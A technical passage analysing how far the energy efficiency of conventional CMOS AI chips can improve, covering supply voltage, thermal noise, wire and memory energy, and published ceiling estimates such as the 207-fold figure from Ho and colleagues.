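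The 36-millivolt minimum is specific to the standard inverter. *Ultra-low-voltage CMOS circuit design* (Galup-Montoro, 2024) reports that the Schmitt trigger, a six-transistor circuit with internal feedback, could in theory work at 31.5 millivolts. In measurements, a ring of these circuits oscillated at 48 millivolts and a frequency divider ran at 76. Large processors would be much harder to build at these voltages because no two transistors are identical. A 30-millivolt difference in threshold voltage changes the current below threshold about threefold, while the on and off currents differ only fourfold at a 36-millivolt supply. Ho and colleagues therefore consider 36 millivolts unrealistic and use 0.1 volts as their lowest value.

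A circuit uses the least energy at a voltage somewhat above the lowest one at which it works. Zhai and colleagues simulated a signal passing through 50 inverters. As they lowered the supply voltage, the energy for charging and discharging fell with the square of the voltage. But below the threshold voltage, the on-current fell exponentially, so the signal took exponentially longer to arrive, and every inverter leaked throughout the delay. Leakage energy overtook switching energy at 180 millivolts, and the total was lowest at 200 millivolts. Changing the threshold voltage does not save energy in this range, because a lower threshold increases the leakage and shortens the delay by the same factor.

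The best voltage depends on how busy the circuit is. Transistors leak even when they aren't switching, so the optimum is higher for circuits that seldom switch and lower for arithmetic units that are constantly busy. In the model by Zhai and colleagues, even the most favorable circuit has an optimum of at least 3n thermal voltages, or about 120 millivolts for the transistors they studied. *A 180-mV Subthreshold FFT Processor Using a Minimum Energy Design Methodology* (Wang and Chandrakasan, 2005) describes a working signal processor that ran at 180 millivolts.

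Conventional chips use about 0.7 volts. Lowering this to 0.2 would reduce the energy of each transition about 12-fold, but the chip would be far slower. Below the threshold voltage, each further reduction of 60 to 90 millivolts makes it about ten times slower. Its owner would have to buy many more chips to do the same work. As long as an AI chip costs several times as much as the electricity it uses in its lifetime, as Ho and colleagues calculated for the H100, the extra chips would cost more than the electricity saved. The present voltage is therefore largely an economic choice, and much cheaper chips or more expensive electricity would favor a lower one.

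### How close planned transistors come to the noise

Thermal noise can also do harm without flipping a bit. Michael Frank of Sandia National Laboratories, a longtime proponent of reversible computing, has argued that noise on a very small gate makes the barrier in the channel fluctuate, which increases leakage. In a workshop talk, Frank (2020) said this problem begins at a gate energy of 1 to 2 electronvolts. An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, or about 39 kT at 300 K. In another talk that year, *Novel Reversible Devices and Systems Implications*, Frank, Shukla and colleagues (2020) gave a minimum energy of about 1 electronvolt, or 40 kT, for the smallest gates.

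The size of the fluctuations makes this plausible. The voltage on a capacitor typically varies by √(kT/C), which is 11% of the supply voltage for a gate that stores 40 kT. At 0.7 volts, that is nearly 80 millivolts, enough to change the current through an off transistor about 20-fold. But 40 kT is a rough design rule, not a strict bound, because the energy needed depends on how much leakage a designer will accept.

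The chip industry's plans come close to that level. Frank and Lewis (2022), in *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing*, examined the 2022 edition of the industry roadmap, which projects transistor designs to 2037. By then, the gate energy per channel would be about 80 kT, twice Frank's minimum, and each channel, a thin silicon sheet, would hold about 14 more electrons when on than when off. The basic devices would become only about twice as energy-efficient in 15 years. In low-voltage operation, the gates of an entire logic cell would store just 50 kT. By the simple error formula, a chip with 10^11 switches at that energy would make about one thermal error a minute.

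Complete circuits use much more than this. Frank and colleagues multiply the minimum gate energy by about 500, because fast logic uses wide transistors, each output drives several gates, and the wires between them need charging. The result is about 80 attojoules per bit, a tenth of what an earlier roadmap projected for the early 2030s. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) similarly puts conventional chips only about a factor of ten from their ultimate low-level limit. The factor of 500 depends on how engineers build fast logic now, so this practical limit is much less firm than the thermal minimum.

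### Transistors that turn off more sharply

The 60-millivolt limit applies at room temperature to transistors in which electrons climb over a barrier. Cooling is the simplest way to lower it. At 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, an ideal transistor of this kind needs only 15 millivolts for each tenfold change in current. Galup-Montoro describes simple oscillators that needed 70 millivolts at room temperature and 27 at 77 K. But even an ideal refrigerator uses 2.9 joules to remove one joule of heat at 77 K, so a cooled chip would have to run at about half its former voltage to break even on energy.

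Other designs change how the transistor works. In a tunnel transistor, electrons pass through a thin barrier by a quantum effect instead of climbing over it. They come from a range of energies with a sharp upper limit, so the device has no tail of high-energy electrons to leak when it is off. The usual problems are low tunneling current, which makes the circuit slow, and defects in the material that give electrons other ways across. A negative-capacitance transistor keeps the ordinary barrier but adds a gate layer made of a ferroelectric, a material with an internal electric polarization that a voltage can reverse. Under the right conditions, this layer amplifies the gate voltage, so a change of less than 60 millivolts at the gate produces a 60-millivolt change at the channel. But the polarization can lag behind the voltage, and researchers have disputed whether some of the steep slopes they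 measured were steady effects or brief ones during switching.

Laboratory devices of both kinds have achieved less than 60 millivolts per decade, often over only part of the range of current that logic needs, but they have not yet changed the voltage of mainstream chips. Murphy and colleagues gave 0.7 to 1 volt as the normal supply for logic in 2026, and the 2022 roadmap projected 0.6 volts as late as 2037, which suggests that the industry was not counting on a steeper switch. A transistor with a swing of 30 millivolts per decade could keep the same ratio between its on and off currents at half the voltage, and with the same capacitance it would use a quarter of the energy. It would still need tens of kT per switch to withstand thermal noise.

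## Wires, memory and control: why an operation costs far more than one switch

A switch needs about 63 kT, or 2.6 × 10^-19 joules, to withstand thermal noise. The H100 uses 700 femtojoules for one FP16 operation, almost three million times as much. Part of the gap exists because today's switches store far more energy than they need to withstand noise. The rest comes from using many switches per operation and from fetching and moving the numbers.

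### From one switch to a multiplier

The 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues describe has about 300 transistors. Typically, about a tenth of a chip's transistors change state in a given cycle, so roughly 30 would switch per multiplication. Those 30 switches would use about 0.008 femtojoules at the thermal minimum, but they use 3 femtojoules with today's best gates, which need 0.1 femtojoules per switch. By the same calculation, a 16-bit multiplier with 4,800 transistors would use about 48 femtojoules, a fifteenth of what the H100 uses.

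The H100 has far more transistors than its multipliers need. With 80 billion transistors and a clock rate of 1.83 billion cycles per second, it has about 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it completes in a cycle. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of these serve FP16 work. A third is about 49,000, ten times as many as the multiplier contains. The surplus includes circuits that decode instructions, hold intermediate results and send numbers to the right place. The factor of ten is rough, partly because an FP16 multiplier handles only 11 significant bits but also has to deal with exponents.

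Designers can reduce this overhead by letting many arithmetic units share one set of control circuits. Graphics processors do this more than ordinary processors, and Google's TPUs, which are built for neural networks, do it even more. This sharing makes a chip less flexible, because units that share instructions must all do the same thing.

### The energy of moving a bit

Miller's *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications* (2016) collects the energy per bit for many kinds of data movement, including several projections for 2017. Ho and colleagues still use most of these figures. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives newer figures for arithmetic and for DRAM, a computer's main memory, which stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor.

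| Step | Energy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 0.1–100 fJ | Ho and colleagues |
| One FP16 operation, arithmetic only | about 150 fJ | Ho and colleagues |
| One 32-bit floating-point operation | 3.7 pJ in 45 nm chips, 1.3 pJ in 7 nm chips | *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* |
| Sending a bit 1 cm across a chip | about 600 fJ | Miller |
| Sending a bit off the chip | 1–20 pJ | Miller |
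| Reading a bit from ordinary DRAM | about 20 pJ | *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* |
| Reading a bit from high-bandwidth memory | 4–7 pJ | *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), used in nearly all leading AI chips, consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed right beside the processor. The HBM row assumes that the published 250 to 450 picojoules refer to 64 bits, like the 1,300 picojoules for ordinary DRAM. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) still gives 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules per 64-bit access, a figure from the era of 45-nanometer chips. That is 3 to 10 times too high for a chip with HBM.

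A DRAM cell stores about 10 femtojoules, and reading a bit takes hundreds of times that much. Most of the reading energy goes into the long lines inside the memory chip and the connection to the processor. Better transistors do little to reduce the energy used by either. Between the 45- and 7-nanometer generations, the energy of arithmetic fell almost threefold, while the energy of an access to ordinary DRAM stayed at about 1,300 picojoules.

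The memory energy per operation depends on how often the chip uses each number it fetches. The H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. At 5 picojoules per bit, that takes 134 watts, about a fifth of the chip's rated power. Spread over FP16 operations at the peak rate, it comes to 0.14 picojoules each. The arithmetic takes perhaps another 0.15 picojoules. This leaves around 0.4 of the total 0.7 picojoules per operation for control and for moving numbers within the chip.

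That budget assumes that each 16-bit number is used in almost 600 operations. When a language model writes text for a single user, each 16-bit weight (one of the model's learned numbers) is used in only two, one multiplication and one addition, before the chip has to read the next. Reading the weight takes 80 picojoules, or 40 per operation, which is nearly 60 times the H100's total energy per operation at its peak rate. AI companies therefore process many users' requests together, so that the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them.

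Direct measurements are consistent with this. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) recorded the power of several AI chips running a small language model. The H100 drew 350 to 420 watts, or 50 to 60% of its rated power, while generating text, even though its arithmetic units spend most of that time waiting for memory. Idle power accounts for about 140 watts and memory access at full speed for about 134. The rest presumably goes into moving data across the chip and running the circuits that handle it.

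### Why wires did not improve with transistors

The capacitance of two metal plates is proportional to their area divided by the gap between them. A wire's capacitance per centimeter therefore depends on its width divided by its distance from its neighbors, and halving both leaves it unchanged. For a square wire in silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, with neighbors one wire's width away on all four sides, the plate formula gives 1.4 picofarads per centimeter, whatever the width. The usual value is 2 picofarads per centimeter, and the electric field around the corners accounts for most of the difference.

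Ho and colleagues checked industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022 and found the figure near 2 throughout. The 2022 roadmap expects no decrease in the following 15 years. Every way of lowering it has a drawback:

- A thinner wire has less capacitance, but its resistance rises faster than its capacitance falls, so signals take longer to arrive.
- A better insulator could reduce capacitance by a factor of four at most, since silicon dioxide has about four times the capacitance of empty space. The best insulators are often too brittle to survive chip manufacturing.
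- Wider spacing lowers the capacitance per centimeter, but it spreads the circuit out, so the wires get longer.

At 2 picofarads per centimeter and 0.7 volts, each transition on a 1-centimeter wire dissipates 490 femtojoules as heat (½ × 2 × 10^-12 farads × 0.7²). At 0.1 volts, it would dissipate 10 femtojoules. The wire makes a transition only when a bit differs from the one before it, which happens half the time in random data, so the average per bit is 245 femtojoules at 0.7 volts and 5 femtojoules at 0.1 volts.

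Moving a 16-bit number one millimeter at 0.7 volts takes about 390 femtojoules, roughly all the energy the H100 uses per operation beyond arithmetic and memory. The chip is almost 3 centimeters across, so it can reach 0.7 picojoules per operation only because its arithmetic units pass numbers to close neighbors and use each number many times.

Long wires also need extra circuits. A thin wire's delay grows with the square of its length, so designers split long wires into segments joined by amplifiers called repeaters. According to Miller, 50 to 80% of the gates on a chip are repeaters. According to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), wires and repeaters use 30 to 60% of a conventional chip's energy, and Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 measurement of about half. The share has probably grown since, because transistors have kept shrinking.

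### Frank's factor of 375 to 600

Even inside a logic circuit, where wires are short, a signal carries much more energy than the smallest possible gate. Frank (2022), in *The Reversible Computing Scaling Path*, compared the two using the industry roadmap of 2015 and found a ratio of 375 to 600. These overheads multiply together:

- Fast logic uses transistors 10 to 20 times wider than the minimum, because a wider transistor delivers more current.
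- Unwanted capacitance within each transistor roughly doubles the total.
- Each input of a logic gate drives about two transistors.
- Each output feeds about three further gates.
- The wires between the gates double the total again.

The rounded factors multiply to between 240 and 480, a little below Frank's ratio. The energy of the roadmap's smallest gate levels off at about 2 electronvolts, so that of a real logic signal would level off at about 1,000 electronvolts (1.6 × 10^-16 joules, or 39,000 kT).

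No physical law fixes any of these factors, but they are hard to remove one at a time. For example, a designer who accepts a slower chip can use transistors of minimum width, which cuts the energy spent on the transistors themselves by 10 to 20 times. By Frank's figures, though, the wires have about as much capacitance as all the transistors they connect, and they don't get shorter unless the whole circuit becomes more compact. If they stay the same length, the total energy falls by a little under half.

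### Bringing memory closer

Since so much of the energy goes into moving data, the obvious remedy is to compute where the data are stored. DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*, point out that some kinds of memory use no power to keep their contents, so a manufacturer can stack many layers of it without overheating the chip. Logic spread among the layers would add little heat as long as most of it is off at any moment.

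HBM is a step in this direction and already uses about 3 to 5 times less energy per bit than ordinary DRAM. Putting logic into the memory chips themselves could save more. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* compares a conventional server, at 3,010 picojoules for one task, with logic inside DRAM, at 170. *Sangam* (2025) proposes a design that joins DRAM to separate logic chips, and estimates about a tenth of an H100's energy for a 7-billion-parameter language model in all but one of the cases it considers. Reading the DRAM still takes 80 to 95% of what remains. Both savings are calculations for proposed or idealized systems, and companies have yet to show them in a large AI data center. (Some designs go further and use the memory cells themselves for analog calculation.)

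The American company Cerebras avoids DRAM during computation by making one processor from a whole silicon wafer and spreading 44 gigabytes of fast memory among the arithmetic units. *The xPU-athalon* reports that moving a byte 161 millimeters on the wafer takes 34,454 times less energy than sending it between two H100s. This can't be a fair comparison of the wires. At 2 picofarads per centimeter and 0.7 volts, moving a byte that far on the wafer takes about 32 picojoules. If the H100s needed 34,454 times as much, two of them at full power could exchange only 1.3 gigabytes per second, but their link carries hundreds of gigabytes per second. The printed formula also divides power by time, although energy is power multiplied by time.

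In the same paper's power readings, the Cerebras machine draws 80% of its rated power when idle, against about 20% for the H100. It has to be busy at least 34% of the time to use as little energy per word fragment as a cluster of 32 H100s. Below that, the energy saved by its short wires doesn't make up for the energy it uses while idle.

Fixing the weights in the wiring would eliminate memory access. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) estimates that such a chip would use 4.05 picojoules per multiplication and addition, 49.6 times less than a graphics processor working with 8-bit integers. But the comparison overstates the graphics processor's energy use. It assumes 20 picojoules per bit for DRAM, the figure for ordinary modules, and 5 picojoules per bit for on-chip wires, enough for about 10 centimeters of wire. With 5 picojoules per bit for memory and one centimeter of wire, the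 advantage falls to about 11-fold, and it shrinks further if the graphics processor serves many users at once. The owner would also need a new chip for every new model.

Lower precision is the only one of these methods with a large gain in ordinary commercial chips. It simplifies the arithmetic and reduces the number of bits to move. A weight in NVIDIA's 4-bit format takes up 4.5 bits including scaling factors, so it needs 3.6 times less memory energy than a 16-bit weight.

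### Stacked transistors and optical links

Manufacturers can also shorten wires by building upward. In June 2026, IBM (2026) announced what it calls the first chip technology below 1 nanometer, which stacks transistors on top of one another. It fits nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, almost twice the density of IBM's 2-nanometer technology from 2021. The "0.7 nanometers" in its name refers to a manufacturing generation, not the size of any part of the chip.

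IBM projects that its newer chip technology will deliver up to 50% more performance or 70% greater energy efficiency than its 2-nanometer chips. The efficiency gain would mean 1.7 times as many operations per joule, or 41% less energy for each. Shorter wires could explain much of this, because doubling the density reduces a circuit's length and width by about 29%, which reduces the capacitance of its wires by about the same proportion. IBM describes tests of working inverters, not a finished processor, and expects production in five years at the earliest. A 1.7-fold gain over the five years between the two announcements is about 11% a year, far below the 40% a year that Epoch AI found for AI chips.

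IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* also estimates that an AI chip made this way could perform 9,000 trillion operations per second, six times as many as today's popular chips. That is an estimate of speed, not energy efficiency. If each operation became only 1.7 times as efficient, running six times as fast would take 3.5 times the power.

Over longer distances, sending a signal by light can take less energy than sending it by wire, because light does not have to charge the line. In an optical link, each photon frees about one electron in a detector, and only the detector and the transistor behind it need charging. A detector with a capacitance of 1 femtofarad needs about 4,400 electrons to reach 0.7 volts. At a typical infrared wavelength, that many photons carry 0.6 femtojoules, whether the link is one centimeter or ten meters long. Losses along the way and inefficient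 lasers raise the energy needed considerably.

The circuits at each end are a bigger obstacle. Signal Integrity Journal calculates that a 1-volt signal delivers 10 milliwatts to a typical copper line on a circuit board. At 112 billion bits per second, this is only 0.09 picojoules per bit, while off-chip links use 1 to 20. Most of the energy therefore goes into amplifying signals, timing them and combining many slow streams into one fast one. An optical link with the same circuits would save little. Miller proposes replacing these circuits with thousands of slower parallel light beams that share one clock. The target is about 10 femtojoules (0.01 picojoules) per bit over 1 centimeter to 10 meters, but Miller did not measure such a link.

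### Whether wire energy has a physical floor

Jacob Cannell argues in the online essay *Brain Efficiency* that physics sets a minimum energy for sending a bit a given distance along a wire. If he is right, ordinary electronics could get below that minimum only by using shorter wires. He divides a wire into segments about one nanometer long, roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron with an energy of 1 electronvolt, and treats each segment as a tiny device that receives a bit and passes it on. Each transfer loses the energy needed to represent a bit reliably, which he puts at about 1 electronvolt, or 0.1 with elaborate error correction. A millimeter of wire contains a million segments, so sending a bit that far would take around 100 femtojoules, or 10 at the low end. Real on-chip wires use about that much, which Cannell takes as support for the model. He concludes that graphics processors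 are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their practical limits.

The essay led to a prize contest for technical criticism, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* quotes the main objections. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, considers a wire 100 micrometers long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. The voltage rises practically at once along the whole wire. Its nanometer-long segments never hold separate bits, so no states merge as the signal passes, and Landauer's bound doesn't apply to each segment.

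Another participant in the debate, who writes as spxtr, tested the claim on a real product, a rigid coaxial cable that loses 10.9 decibels per 100 meters at 5 gigahertz. If 1 watt enters 100 meters of this cable, about 0.92 watts turn into heat. With ideal coding, the cable could carry about 160 billion bits per second, so the loss is 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, some 170 times below Cannell's lower figure. No real receiver gets close to ideal coding here, but plain on-off signaling at 10 billion bits per second would lose only 0.9 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, which is still below Cannell's lower figure. The signal could also be thousands of times weaker and still be far above the thermal noise.

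A coaxial cable is much thicker than an on-chip wire, so it leaves open whether thin wires have a floor. The noise formula for a capacitor suggests that they don't. Thermal noise on a wire of capacitance C is typically √(kT/C), and a signal 20 times as large is easy to distinguish from it. The energy lost per transition is then

½C × (20 × √(kT/C))² = 200 kT.

The minimum energy needed to send a signal above the noise does not depend on the wire's capacitance or length. A longer wire has more capacitance but less voltage noise, so it can use a smaller signal. In a one-millimeter wire, the noise is 0.14 millivolts, and a 3-millivolt signal would be enough. At 0.7 volts, the same wire uses about 60,000 times as much energy.

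Chips use the higher voltage because the transistor at the far end of the wire does not respond to 3 millivolts. An amplifier could boost the signal, and memory chips use amplifiers to read small signals on their internal lines. But amplifiers take energy, space and time, and interference from neighboring wires is usually much larger than thermal noise. These are serious engineering problems, but they don't set a minimum energy per millimeter of wire.

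Cannell's figure matches real wires at 1 volt by coincidence. At that voltage, a wire with a capacitance of 2 picofarads per centimeter holds about 1.2 electrons per nanometer, close to the one electron per segment that Cannell assumes. The match fails at other voltages. At 0.1 volts, the ordinary formula gives 1 femtojoule per millimeter, a tenth of Cannell's minimum for that voltage. The contest's organizer, a self-described layman who had been sympathetic to Cannell's view, came to think the segment model was "likely invalid".

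Cannell's practical argument is stronger. In his summary for *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he accepts that some connections, such as optical ones, can avoid the loss, but argues that they are too large or slow for the dense wiring inside a chip. Light with a wavelength of about a micrometer does need components far bigger than a transistor, and Miller's proposals mostly concern distances above a centimeter. The supply voltage will therefore still determine the energy used by short wires between ordinary transistors. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1 volts, the lowest value that Ho and colleagues consider realistic, would reduce the energy from 49 femtojoules per millimeter to 1.

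## How much further conventional chips could improve

Lower voltages, shorter wires and simpler circuits would all save energy. Ho and colleagues combined these savings in one model to estimate the conventional ceiling, the highest efficiency that ordinary digital CMOS could reach. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule. They convert this to 2.9 × 10^14 FP16 operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

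### The energy of one operation

The model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of transistors that switch in one operation. Each switch also charges one wire, of average length L and capacitance C per unit length, to the supply voltage V. The wire term is CV² because it covers both charging and discharging. Ho and colleagues leave out leakage, data storage and the brief short circuit while a gate switches because they expect these to change the result little.

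| Quantity | Range | Midpoint | Basis for the low end | Basis for the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J | lowest published estimate | a little above the highest published estimate |
| N, switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 | a tenth of a 300-transistor multiplier | the whole multiplier, plus ten times as much circuitry for control |
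| C, wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | 0.63 pF/cm | a tenfold improvement | present wires |
| L, wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm | transistors 2.5 nm wide | industry plans for 2037 |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V | somewhat below the most efficient voltage in simulations | industry plans for 2037 |

Building the gates and adders of a 4-bit multiplier separately takes 368 transistors. Ho and colleagues lower this count to 300 because designing the circuit as a whole would save some.

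Wire length is the least direct estimate. Dividing the H100's power among its switching transistors implies about 240 nanometers of wire for each. This calculation assumes 1 volt and that all the power goes to the wires, but assuming 0.7 volts and half the power gives nearly the same answer. The gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, is 48 nanometers in a recent manufacturing process, so the wire is five times as long as the pitch. Ho and colleagues then multiply possible future pitches by five. For their longest wire, they use a pitch of 38 nanometers, the industry roadmap's projection for 2037. For their shortest, they assume a transistor five times as wide as its gate, with a half-nanometer gate, the size of the repeating unit in a silicon crystal, compared with the 12-nanometer gates in IBM's 2-nanometer process.

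The midpoints in the table are geometric means, which suit ranges this wide. At these midpoints, the transistors use 52 attojoules per operation and the wires use 55 (an attojoule is 10^-18 J). The total of 107 attojoules corresponds to 9.3 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule, twice the published estimate.

The published figure is lower because Ho and colleagues drew random values from each range thousands of times, instead of using the midpoints, and calculated the efficiency for each draw. They treated every doubling within a range as equally likely. The two energies add, so a low value for one can't offset a high value for the other. If the transistors used ten times their midpoint energy and the wires a tenth of theirs, the total would be about 525 attojoules, five times the midpoint total. Swapping the two gives nearly the same result. Draws like these lower the average efficiency to 4.7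 × 10^15.

The results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction, so the ceiling has roughly a two-thirds chance of lying between 40 and 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. Part of this spread comes from an adjustment for possible links between capacitance, wire length and voltage. Ho and colleagues did not know the strength or direction of these links, so they varied both at random.

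The paper's range for the wires alone is wrong. Ho and colleagues report limits of 1.5 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^18 operations per joule, but their parameters give 2.4 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^19. Multiplying by V instead of V² produces the printed numbers. The error doesn't seem to have affected the main result. Sampling the ranges independently gives about 5 × 10^15 with V² and about half that with V, so the simulation probably used V².

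### What the result depends on

The number of switches per operation is the most uncertain quantity, with a hundredfold range. If all the values vary independently, it accounts for 63% of the variance in the logarithm of the transistor energy and 45% of the variance in the logarithm of the wire energy. Voltage is the second-largest source of variance for the wires, at 27%, because wire energy depends on the square of the voltage.

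However, the number of switches matters less for the gain over the H100. If a tenth of the H100's 80 billion transistors switch in each clock cycle, each switch uses about 48 attojoules, counting everything on the chip. An FP16 operation then takes 14,800 switches. Dividing by 16, as Ho and colleagues do to convert from FP16 to FP4, gives 925 switches per FP4 operation. The midpoints are based on 300 switches at 0.36 attojoules each. The gain is therefore threefold from fewer switches and about 130-fold from lower energy per switch. For the wires, the saving comes from lower voltage (eightfold), shorter length (fivefold) and lower capacitance (threefold).

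The industry does not expect most of this to happen soon. The 2022 roadmap projects that V will fall to 0.6 volts and the gate pitch to 38 nanometers by 2037. If capacitance stays the same, these changes would reduce the energy per wire by only a factor of 1.7.

The most optimistic values are also physically impossible in combination. A 12.5-nanometer wire with a tenth of today's capacitance, charged to 0.1 volts, would hold a sixth of an electron's charge. Charging and discharging it would release 2.5 × 10^-21 joules, which is less than the Landauer bound. This can happen in the model because it includes a minimum energy for transistors but not for wires. At the midpoint values, a wire holds about five electrons and uses 45 kT per cycle, still below the roughly 200 kT that the earlier calculations for memory cells and wires suggested a signal needs to be distinguishable from thermal noise.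 At 200 kT per switch, the ceiling is 4 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule with 300 switches per operation, which is close to the published estimate, and 4 × 10^16 with 30 switches. The central estimate is therefore plausible as a physical limit for this kind of circuit, but the upper tail of the distribution is too optimistic.

Memory is a more serious omission. Ho and colleagues consider mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and assume they are representative. At the ceiling, an FP16 operation would use 3.4 femtojoules. Reading data from the H100's memory at full speed takes about 140 femtojoules per operation, 40 times as much. If future chips read memory as often and at the same energy per bit, memory alone would limit them to about 7 × 10^12 FP16 operations per joule, only five times the H100's efficiency. A chip can read less often if it stores more data near its arithmetic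 units, but in matrix multiplication the number of times it can reuse each value grows only with the square root of that storage. To get near the ceiling, a chip would need to use far less energy on memory access as well as have better logic.

The estimate also leaves out speed. Ho and colleagues justify ignoring leakage by pointing to transistors that might leak as little as 5 × 10^-16 amperes. But at a given supply voltage, a transistor that leaks less when off also carries less current when on. With the ideal swing of 60 millivolts per decade and a supply of 0.1 volts, the current when on is at most 46 times the leakage, so a transistor with such low leakage would take microseconds to switch. Ignoring leakage is more reasonable near the midpoint voltage. There, FinFETs with the leakage that Ho and colleagues cite for existing designs, 2 × 10^-13 amperes, would switch in about a nanosecond,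 which is still about ten times slower than today's transistors, and leakage would add only a few percent to the energy.

Ho and colleagues estimate a 50% chance that progress will end before another 207-fold gain in energy efficiency. Their model describes a chip built for energy efficiency above all else, so the chance that commercial chips will stop short of 207-fold is presumably higher. Few buyers would accept a chip ten times slower to save electricity, since an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and uses only about $3,000 of electricity in five years.

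However, the estimate excludes some fairly ordinary technologies. Ho and colleagues define a conventional chip as one that computes digitally with electric charge, loses its signal energy, keeps memory separate from logic and contains no engineered nanomaterials. This excludes reversible and analog circuits, but also optical links and computing inside memory chips. Read literally, the last condition would even exclude the nanosheet transistors that manufacturers are now adopting, because their silicon sheets are about 5 to 7 nanometers thick. But Ho and colleagues clearly mean to include the industry's mainstream plans.

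### Headroom in FP16 and FP4

The 207-fold figure also depends on how the energy per operation changes with the number format. Ho and colleagues assume it grows with the square of the number of bits, so an FP16 operation takes 16 times as much energy as an FP4 operation. If all the energy went into moving data, the ratio would be 4. For a site with 40,000 Rubin chips, NVIDIA lists 1.4 × 10^21 FP4 operations per second in training and 1.6 × 10^20 in FP16, a ratio of 8.75, which falls between the two.

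| FP16 energy relative to FP4 | FP16 ceiling (FLOP/J) | Room above the H100 | Room above Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 2.9 × 10^14 | 207-fold | 130- to 170-fold |
| 8.75 times | 5.4 × 10^14 | 380-fold | 240- to 310-fold |
| 4 times | 1.2 × 10^15 | 830-fold | 530- to 680-fold |

No conversion is necessary for FP4. Rubin performs 15 to 19 trillion FP4 operations per joule, depending on its power rating, and the ceiling is 240 to 310 times higher. The newest chips have about as much room to improve in FP4 as the H100 had in FP16.

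A 207-fold gain takes 7.7 doublings. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited a doubling time of 2.7 years for graphics processors, and at that rate chips would reach the ceiling 21 years after the H100, in about 2043. At Epoch AI's more recent figure of 40% a year, they would reach it after 16 years, in 2038. If the 40% rate is instead applied from Rubin in 2026, they would reach it between about 2041 and 2043. Because the ceiling is uncertain, any of these dates could be about five years earlier or later.

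These dates are probably too early, because few bits are left to remove. The gain would have to come mainly from lower voltages and shorter wires, where progress is much slower.

### Roadmaps and Frank's tenfold limit

The chip industry's own projections show how slow that progress could be. The 2020 edition of its roadmap, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS 2020), forecast that the energy per switch would fall by about 11% with each new generation until 2034. Five such steps make a 1.8-fold improvement in 14 years, or about 4% a year. Most of it would come from using fewer fins in each transistor, which makes circuits more compact and shortens their wires.

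The 2022 IRDS edition projects hardly more improvement, with low-level efficiency roughly doubling by 2037, as Frank and Lewis noted. The IRDS has since published a full edition in 2024 and an update in 2025. A 2026 roadmap from imec, a Belgian research center for chip manufacturing, suggests that shorter wires will bring little further improvement. According to Tom's Hardware, imec expects the gate pitch, the distance between neighboring transistor gates, to stop shrinking in 2030.

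Manufacturers will still be able to fit more transistors on a chip, but they may not be able to use them all. In a 2023 presentation for Sandia National Laboratories, Michael Frank calculated that the roadmap's increases in density and speed could raise a chip's output per square centimeter 14.6-fold by 2037. With only twice the efficiency, power would rise about sevenfold, so a 700-watt chip would draw around 5,000 watts. To keep the power constant, the clock would have to run at about a seventh of its projected speed.

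Frank put the low-level limit of conventional CMOS at about ten times the efficiency of current technology. The roadmap includes a factor of two, and he estimated that another factor of four would bring transistors to the point where thermal noise causes problems. His estimate is lower than that of Ho and colleagues because he assumes the overheads of present circuits will remain. He expects the energy of a typical logic signal to stop falling at around 200 attojoules in about 2030. Ho and colleagues' midpoint estimates imply 0.36 attojoules for a transistor and its wire. Even allowing for the fact that one signal drives several transistors, the two figures differ by about two orders of magnitude.

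If chip designs otherwise stayed the same, Frank's tenfold gain would raise Rubin's efficiency to between 1.5 and 1.9 × 10^14 FP4 operations per joule. The central estimate of Ho and colleagues is 25 to 30 times higher, a difference of two of their standard deviations.

Chip designs are unlikely to stay the same, though. Frank compared ASCI Red, the leading supercomputer of 1997, with Frontier, its counterpart in 2022. Frontier does about 41,600 times as many operations per joule. Its smallest gates use 200 times less energy, so better design of chips and whole machines must account for the other factor of about 208. AI chips have less to gain from better design because designers have already removed much of the overhead. The H100 has roughly ten times as many transistors for FP16 work as its multipliers need. Removing all of that surplus and improving the devices tenfold would together raise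 efficiency about 100-fold. This is half the figure of Ho and colleagues, but most of their gain comes from switches that use less energy rather than from simpler designs.

The roadmap and Frank's estimate are better for forecasting the next 10 to 15 years, because they describe transistors that manufacturers know how to make. The 207-fold figure is more useful as an estimate of where such circuits would eventually reach physical limits.

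The U.S. government has set a more ambitious target. The Department of Energy's *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap* (2024) describes the government's microelectronics program, which aims for a 1,000-fold improvement, according to Kaarsberg (2024). Achieving that over two decades would require efficiency to double every two years, about the rate of recent AI chips. The program also covers other electronics, such as power converters. For processors, 1,000-fold is near the upper end of the range that Ho and colleagues consider likely, so reaching it would probably require some unconventional hardware.

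### Forethought's estimate from the Landauer bound

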